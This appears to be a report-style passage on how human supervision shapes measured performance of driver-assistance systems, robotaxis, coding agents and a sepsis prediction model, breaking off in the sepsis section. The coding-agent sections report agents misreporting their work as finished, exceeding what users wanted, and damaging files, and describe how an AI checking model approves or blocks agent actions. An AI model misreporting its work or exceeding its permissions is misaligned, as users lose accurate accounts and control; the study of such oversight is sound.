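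## Crash and mileage records of supervised and driverless cars

Carmakers, unlike experimenters, have records of billions of miles driven by ordinary customers, who supervised their cars with their usual care. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because drivers choose when to switch the system on and the company that sells it usually decides what counts as a crash.

### How Tesla calculates its figures

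Tesla publishes the largest record of this kind, for the level 2 system it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Its cars report collisions automatically. According to the news article *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, a "major collision" is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and it counts as an FSD collision if FSD was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. Tesla divides miles driven by the number of these collisions and compares the result with the figures for other cars.

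In November 2025 Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving (FSD). Koopman shows in *New Tesla FSD safety data* how much such a number depends on the baseline. On what appear to be Tesla's highway figures, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision and the average American vehicle went 1.5 million, so FSD had 5.9 times fewer major collisions per mile. But Teslas that people drove themselves, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, went about 5 million miles per major collision, so FSD had only 1.8 times fewer than those cars.

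The February 2026 figures cover all road types in North America and follow the same pattern (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, 2026).

| | Major collisions | Miles driven | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
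| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8.0 times |

The two largest advantages come partly from comparing new cars with old ones. The average vehicle on American roads is more than 12 years old, and the Teslas without active safety features are early models, not new cars with the features switched off. A new Tesla already has those features, so the relevant advantage for someone deciding whether to turn on FSD in one is 2.4 times.

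Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid", because all the cars send the same kind of data. It says the comparison with the US average merely reinforces the conclusion, but it still advertises the larger number from that comparison. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of the company, reports that by November 2026 the claim had reached nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

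### The disputed choices

In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), they make several of the same criticisms as Koopman.

Tesla counts different kinds of crash for its own cars and for the US average. For its own cars, it counts crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and it counts every vehicle involved. Many of those vehicles had milder crashes, which makes the average driver look worse. The senators say Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes instead. Tesla replies that the other federal databases fit its definition less well, since one covers mostly property-damage crashes and another only fatal ones. It also points out that many crashes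 are never reported to the police, which makes the average driver look better. None of this affects the figure of 2.4, because Tesla uses the same definition throughout its own fleet.

Tesla's five-second window affects the comparison between FSD and manual driving. Tesla says the window allows for drivers who notice a hazard and take over just before impact, but federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers a car into a dangerous position and the driver switches it off six seconds before the crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in Liang and colleagues' review suggests that five seconds covers most last-moment takeovers, though some drivers need much longer. However, a 30-second window includes drivers who switched FSD off routinely and then crashed for unrelated reasons. In the February figures, moving 100 collisions from manual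 driving to FSD would reduce FSD's advantage from 2.4 to about 2.1.

A driver-assistance system can also appear safer because it is used on easier roads. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's figures for its older Autopilot system from 2018 to 2021. Cars using Autopilot seemed to crash 43% less often than cars with active safety features alone. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of the other cars' miles, and crashes were twice as frequent per mile on other roads. That difference alone would make Autopilot's crash rate about 37% lower. After Goodall adjusted for road type, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10%.

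In North America in 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company compiled for European regulators, therefore compares the two separately on each type of road. FSD still had between 40% and 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road.

Some highways can be much more dangerous than others, and the same highway can be much more dangerous on a wet night. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving is, and that they are not causal estimates. Koopman mentions reports that Full Self-Driving (FSD) switches itself off in sun glare, which leaves the human with some of the hardest miles. The drivers may differ too, as people who pay for FSD might be older or live in areas with better roads. A stronger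 comparison would follow the same drivers on the same roads at similar times, with FSD on and off.

Tesla may receive no data when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says this happened. Government records don't depend on that equipment, so the missing crashes make Tesla's cars look safer in the comparison with the US average. In comparisons within Tesla's own fleet, they make FSD look safer only if a larger share of collisions is missing for cars using FSD than for cars driven without it.

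Koopman concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's report supported no useful conclusion about safety, and that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous. The later breakdown by road type makes it less likely that a fair comparison would show this. Tesla drivers have probably had fewer crashes per mile in which airbags deployed with FSD on, but it is not known how much of the difference FSD caused.

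### European figures and a postponed vote

The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, which gave Tesla a second group of customers to study. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the results for about 70,000 users in five countries up to late August.

| | Collisions with FSD | Distance with FSD | Collisions, manual | Distance, manual | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
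| Highways | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km | 5.2 times |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km | 2.8 times |
| All roads | 12 | 102.1 million km | 627 | 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 times |

The manually driven cars were again Teslas with active safety features. FSD drivers did 64% of their distance on highways, and manual drivers did 45%. If FSD drivers had also done 45% of their distance on highways, and their collision rate on each type of road had stayed the same, their advantage would have been about 3.1 times instead of 4.1.

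Twelve collisions is also a very small sample. The true average for that distance could be anywhere from about 6 to 21 and still produce 12 by chance, so even without the road adjustment, the advantage could be from 2.4 to 8 times. In July, Tesla had put the advantage at 5.2 times, based on 65 million kilometres of data.

Tesla wants the whole EU to accept the Dutch approval, which takes the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The governments' technical committee scheduled only 25 minutes of further discussion for 6 October, when many people had expected a vote, according to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (2026). The next meeting was postponed from 1 to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). By then nearly a dozen countries had followed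 the Dutch, with Italy the largest, but France had rejected the system in July. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, notes in its *Q&A* (2026) that a vote is possible on 15 December and that the product is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

The committee also has to consider how drivers would supervise the system. Tesla seeks exemptions that would let FSD start manoeuvres without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can watch them. Another exemption would let FSD start a manoeuvre even when it has detected that the driver is distracted. In support, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. But this figure comes from the North American version of the driver monitoring.

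### The driver's share of the result

Even a perfect version of Tesla's comparison would measure drivers with FSD against drivers without it, not FSD alone. In its European filing, Tesla itself attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers taking over and to the monitoring that keeps them attentive. Tesla says that judging the system only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its design.

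The combined result for driver and system is the right one for a regulator deciding whether customers may use FSD under supervision. But it doesn't show what share of the system's errors drivers caught, which is the most important number for anyone who wants to remove the driver. In February's figures, cars using FSD went 5.3 million miles per major collision. Suppose that every one of those collisions began with a system error the driver failed to catch. Then, if drivers caught more than about 58% of the errors that would otherwise have led to a major collision, FSD alone would have more major collisions per mile than a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

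Nobody knows what share of FSD's would-be collisions human supervisors prevent. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, 93% of drivers avoided the barrier. If supervisors prevented the same share of FSD's collisions, FSD alone would have a major collision every 370,000 miles, compared with the US average of one every 660,000. But other road users cause many collisions that no supervisor could prevent. If half of FSD's recorded collisions were of that kind, the figure would be about 690,000 miles, slightly better than the US average. The same record is therefore consistent with FSD alone being much worse than the average driver or about as good.

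### Counting takeovers

A record of when drivers took over would narrow the range. A writer for the car news site InsideEVs would like to see how often Autopilot and FSD disengage and how often drivers take over to avoid a hazard.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to file yearly disengagement reports, which listed the miles driven and the times the technology failed or a test driver had to take control for safety. Newspapers and investors often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

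Ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement is misleading because the figure depends on the test driver's instructions as much as on the software. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and its tests will probably be safer. The figure also depends on the route. A car that needs help every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads may be worse than one that needs it every 1,000 miles in a crowded city centre. And if companies compete on this figure, their drivers have a reason to hesitate when they should take over.

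A better method is to work out what would have happened without the takeover. Engineers use the recording of the drive to recreate the moment when the driver stepped in, then let the software keep driving in a simulator. They also have to simulate other road users, because a cyclist who braked when the real car swerved might have acted differently if it hadn't. If the simulated car hits something, they count it as a crash that the driver prevented and estimate how bad it would have been.

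Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles with two crashes and 1,000 takeovers by safety drivers, and simulation finds that 20 of the takeovers prevented a crash. Without the drivers, the fleet would have crashed about 22 times. But if the simulation is wrong about 1% of the other 980 takeovers, and those also prevented crashes, there would have been about ten more. Small errors in how simulated pedestrians behave can therefore change the estimate a great deal, and the company testing the car usually builds the simulator too. Simulation also can't show what would have happened later in the drive, because without the takeover the car would have reached the next junction at a different moment.

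### Federal crash reports without miles

NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated cars since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Companies must report certain crashes if a level 2 or higher system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. They don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way of comparing companies. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information.

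In these reports, crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance reached a monthly record of 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). We should expect record counts when use is growing fast, even if the system is getting safer.

Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. It counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026, more than two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Early in the year, customers were driving about 20 million miles a day with FSD. At that pace they would have driven about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, which works out to one airbag crash per 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's own February figure. This estimate is rough because the crash count may include crashes with Autopilot and the mileage may include driving outside the United States. But it does not support the headline's claim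 that FSD has become less safe than human drivers.

A crash rate can also rise because people use the system in harder places. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway grew from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla's US baseline has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it. If FSD has the same ratio, the shift would raise its overall collision rate by about 7% without any change in the software.

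### Waymo's driverless record

Removing the driver is the most direct way to find out how well a car drives alone. Waymo has run a public robotaxi service without drivers since 2020. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The comparison covers only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

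Crash counts for human drivers and robotaxis are hard to compare fairly because human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, while a robotaxi company had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the federal crash descriptions one by one. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents from Waymo and other companies. They excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property or with a human driving, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver.

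The answer depends on the researchers' judgment, and they say their method will become unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. But they addressed several of the problems with Tesla's figures. They excluded freeway driving from the human data because driverless Waymos didn't use freeways in those years. They counted Waymo's supervised and driverless crashes separately, and they counted a crash against the automation if a test driver had taken over only to try to avoid it. However, they couldn't match the human and Waymo driving by time of day, and Waymo chose where its cars operated.

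Based on 64 crashes, and allowing only for chance, the reduction is between roughly 59% and 75%. It varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Overall, Waymo's cars were involved in 81% fewer injury crashes. Koopman notes that Waymo claims 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, based on a more careful benchmark than Tesla's.

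Waymo's 79% reduction means 4.8 times fewer crashes. Tesla's figure of eight or nine times fewer is for cars with a driver ready to prevent a crash, which Waymo's cars don't have, so the two aren't directly comparable. A driver can take over from FSD when the road gets difficult, and a crash more than five seconds later doesn't count against FSD. A driverless car has to deal with the difficulty or stop, and its record includes any crash that follows.

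The study could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the company publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors publish little or nothing.

### Remote staff

A driverless car may still have human help, which the SAE standard divides into two kinds. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the car, for example on how to get around a blocked lane, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

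Remote assistance probably does little to prevent sudden crashes, since an adviser who answers a request can't react in a fraction of a second to a child running into the road. It may do much more to keep the service running. Waymo's crash rate is therefore close to what the cars would achieve unaided, but their record of completed trips may not be. Judging how much a service depends on its remote staff requires knowing how often cars request help, how long they wait and what happens when nobody answers. Federal crash reports contain a field for the type of operator, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance.

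Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the operator took over. Tesla nevertheless reported the automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it didn't record the remote operator in the field meant for that. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, included no case of remote driving. A crash count doesn't distinguish a remote driver's mistake, which it would be unfair to blame on Tesla's software, from the software's need for help.

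### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch for danger. It began removing these monitors on 22 January 2026. The crash records don't clearly show what a supervisor contributes, although the change resembles a natural experiment on that question.

Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which by Fortune's comparison would mean the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. But robotaxi companies report bumps that ordinary drivers don't. If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, as Teoh and colleagues found for earlier robotaxi crashes, there would have been about three such crashes, or one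 every 260,000 miles. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025.

By Motorhead's count, the robotaxis had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles without monitors through September 2026. That is about one every 83,000 miles, a lower rate than the early figure with monitors. This doesn't show that monitors made the cars less safe, because Tesla had several months to improve the software and presumably removed monitors first where it expected the least trouble. With so few crashes, the difference could also be chance.

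Comparing the crash records of supervised and driverless cars can be misleading. Test drivers are on board because the tests are risky, so supervised cars can have the worse record even when the supervision helps. Tesla's newer Cybercab, built to operate without a driver, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

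### Zero incidents in 380,000 miles

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported. Zero is the best possible result, but how much it proves depends on the distance. If incidents happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

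e^(−rn)

The highest incident rate that fits the record at 95% confidence is the rate r per mile at which the chance of no incidents in n miles is 5%. That gives r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. For 380,000 miles, it is one incident per 127,000 miles.

Whether that record is good depends on what "notable" means. If it means a crash that sets off an airbag, Tesla's November 2025 figures put the US average off the highway at one major collision per 505,000 miles. A driver with that rate would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that the robotaxis do better, Tesla would need about 1.5 million miles without a major collision. For fatal crashes, Goodall cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show that they match the national rate.

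Tesla's claim of zero notable incidents is false if "notable" means any crash that Tesla has to report. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so there had been at least six by the end of June. Six crashes in 380,000 miles is one every 63,000 miles. They may all have been trivial, but a company that announces zero incidents should define in advance what counts as one. General Motors similarly claims that its Super Cruise system has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, but that result depends on who decides fault.

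Tesla's mileage has grown quickly since July. Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026) reports that the company announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September. In October, Tesla published its first safety report on the robotaxis. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, says they had driven 4.99 million km (about 3.1 million miles) with no injuries and no airbag deployments. It adds that human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance.

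These claims are much better because they name specific outcomes. If human drivers would average four airbag crashes over that distance, a fleet with the same rate would have only a 2% chance of none. But the service runs only from 6 a.m. to midnight, so a benchmark that includes the early hours, when more people drive drunk or tired, would bias the comparison in the robotaxis' favor. The claim of no injuries also conflicts with Motorhead's count, which includes a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital.

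## How coding agents are supervised in everyday use

Coding agents can leave a fuller record of supervision than cars do, because the software logs each request for permission and each time the user steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of such records. They come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the Anthropic API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models.

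The study divides Claude Code's work into turns, each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

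There are two newer sets of records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses Claude Code use at companies in spring 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The table gives both studies' results for Claude Code.

| | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | Baumann and colleagues |
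|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to January 2026 | Spring 2026 | February to September 2026 |
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes | 94 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% to 9% | Not measured | 4.5% |

Jellyfish's figures run high because it counts in whole minutes and includes time the agent spends waiting. One agent it looked at ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish. A long turn therefore doesn't always mean a lot of unsupervised work.

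### Approving each step or watching the agent

A user can approve each command or file change before Claude carries it out, or let Claude work and stop it if something looks wrong. Claude waits if a user who approves each step leaves, but it keeps working unsupervised if the user was only watching. Even when the user is watching, an interruption may come too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

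A request for approval may not give the user enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Someone who watches the whole task is more likely to notice that the agent has misunderstood it.

Developers also supervise a coding agent outside its turns. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that this supervision can begin when developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continue as they verify the results.

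### Whether experienced users still supervise

Anthropic believes that experienced users still supervise agents but have moved from approving actions to watching. Other evidence partly supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected Claude, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent was writing nearly all the code.

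Users can interrupt a coding agent more often without catching more errors. A new user who spots a bad command can refuse permission, but someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise as users switched approvals off, even if they noticed the same number of mistakes. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic found that 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% were because the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

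The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who trusted Claude less may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it with extra safeguards, and they more often approved actions without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers who did so. An action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code, so even a careful code reviewer can miss it.

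People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. On the API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, and it considers both figures upper bounds. Experienced users do supervise their agents, but nobody has shown that they catch as large a share of errors as new users do.

### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that its staff intervened less while getting better results. But that would also happen if Claude made fewer mistakes and the staff watched it just as closely. To show that the staff had been supervising too much, Anthropic would have to compare more and less supervision of the same model on similar tasks.

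The study also compares METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, but concludes that they suggest an overhang.

The longest turns grew smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which is better evidence because it suggests that users were learning to delegate more to models they already had. Jellyfish, however, saw the longest turns lengthen when Claude Opus 4.7 came out. There may well be an overhang for work that is easy to check and undo, but usage records alone aren't enough to determine its size.

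### Errors that nobody noticed

Usage logs generally end with the session. A developer may read every line of the code the next morning or release it unread, and Anthropic can't tell which. The logs also can't show errors that nobody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 cases in 20,574 sessions where an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended. They counted a case only if the developer objected in the chat, so the data leave out problems that the developer missed or fixed by hand without comment.

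In 23% of these cases, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying it had finished when it hadn't. Developers who believed such a report had no reason to object, so the true number of misreports is probably higher. As with drivers' takeovers, the record includes errors that people caught but not the total number of errors, so it can't be used to calculate what share of errors people caught.

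In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much the user's knowledge matters, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript and also judged whether the session succeeded. Among novices, 15% of sessions ended in success supported by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

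This fits the idea that the same agent performs better under a better supervisor, but the measures of expertise and success overlap. One sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is more likely to have passing tests as evidence of success. The overlap doesn't explain the whole difference, because novices also did worse by a looser standard that required no such evidence. They at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the more knowledgeable users.

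### Approval fatigue and automatic permission

People who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves neither carelessness nor trust. An attentive user would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

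Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous permission request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling the testers what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that research on vigilance predicts.

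A quarter of interactive sessions with coding agents started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no check. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over the approvals.

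Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point. Auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 commands that people approved.

These results favour auto mode only over inattentive people. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and the commands were meant to be obvious. An earlier version of auto mode did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

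Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A model now usually makes the first check on a risky action, while the user judges the result or watches for trouble. If the user does neither, the agent is working without human supervision, even though the model is still checking it. The February figures on auto-approval are from before this change, when users had to choose to stop approving actions themselves.

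### Devin and the month of tests

Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's Scott Wu (2024) reported that it solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, while the best earlier model had solved 4.8%. Testers had told the other models which files to edit, but nobody told Devin, so Wu called it "unassisted". He wrote that customers could have Devin work alongside an engineer or complete tasks alone for the engineer to review.

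Staff at Answer.AI, a company that regularly tries AI programming tools, gave Devin 20 tasks and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). They counted 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. They often handed over a task in a chat and came back to it later. Devin spent more than a day attempting something a hosting service didn't support. One tester worked through its attempts at another task for several hours, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

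Devin succeeded on 3 of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, or 15%, which is close to the rate Cognition reported. The tasks were different and 20 is a small sample, but Cognition's own figure already implied that Devin would usually fail when it worked alone. Cognition compared Devin with earlier models that had no human help during the task, while Answer.AI compared it with doing the work themselves or steering a tool step by step, and counted the time spent rescuing failed attempts.

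The testers preferred tools such as Cursor, an AI code editor, because these let them correct mistakes earlier. They didn't repeat all 20 tasks with those tools, so their test can't show how many failures closer supervision would have prevented. The test is also nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence of how Devin performs today.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, the company that makes the tool of the same name, published an experiment in which it had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work and others wrote the code, while a "judge" agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin's team had tried a separate role for quality control but dropped it because it slowed the work down. He wrote that the agents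 were making "meaningful progress". Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* reports that Cursor's chief executive went further, announcing that the agents had built a browser and that the system "ran uninterrupted for one week".

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) describes trying to build the browser from its published code and getting 34 errors. The developer also checked the last 100 saved versions, and none built cleanly. Three days later, after Cursor had added instructions, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) built the browser and found it very impressive, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. It showed Google's home page and his own site legibly, with some obvious faults.

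Lin judged whether agents could make progress on a large project under another agent's supervision. Embedding-shapes judged what a stranger would get by downloading the result, with no engineer to repair it first. Willison tested a later version, and he doesn't say in his review whether people or agents had fixed it. Who fixed it matters for the claim that agents built the browser by themselves, but not for whether the browser eventually worked.

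Embedding-shapes then built a browser by steering a single agent for three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the browser took 20,000 lines of code and displayed web pages. The two projects used different tools and may have had different goals, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But it shows that one person's steady attention can accomplish a lot, and that the number of lines agents write is a poor measure of what they achieve.

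### "AI writes most of our code"

The same problem affects claims about how much code AI writes. In Baumann and colleagues' data, agents wrote 55% of the lines that developers committed, meaning saved to the project's history. That average combines very different sessions. Agents wrote practically all the committed code in 41% of sessions and none in 25%.

The 55% also counts only code that someone kept. About 59% of what the agents wrote was committed, and users left out most of the rest. In sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, 65% was committed, which could mean that the code was better or that users examined it less. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in commits from those sessions, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't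 prove that less human involvement caused the weaknesses.

The reviewer may also be an AI system. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers hand over reviewing to agents more extensively than any other part of supervision, although some still read the code themselves after several rounds of agent review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce.

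"AI writes 90% of our code" could describe a company whose engineers read every change and send half of them back, or one where a second agent approves the changes and nobody reads them. Only the second company's products come close to showing what agents can do alone, because the first company's products also depend on its engineers' work. Even at the second company, people may have chosen the tasks and fixed the faults that customers reported.

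## Hospital decision support judged before and after clinicians act

Engineers who repair an agent's code improve a product that people credit to AI. Clinicians can improve an AI system's results less visibly, because some hospital software bases its predictions on the tests and drugs they order. The best-studied example is software that warns of sepsis.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Its first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want software that spots sepsis before their staff do. One of the most widely used tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic, whose medical records software runs in many American hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes,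 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

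A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, which builds up when organs are short of oxygen. The doctor may also start antibiotics, and all these orders go into the patient's record. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor, so ordering them could raise the patient's score. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later, the model is credited with predicting it, a problem researchers call label leakage.

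A simple hypothetical model shows how much leakage can matter. It gives a high score to anyone whose doctor has ordered a blood culture and a low score to everyone else. Suppose doctors order a culture before the formal onset for half of the patients who develop sepsis, and for 10% of the others. The model's AUROC is 0.70, even though it gives doctors no new information.

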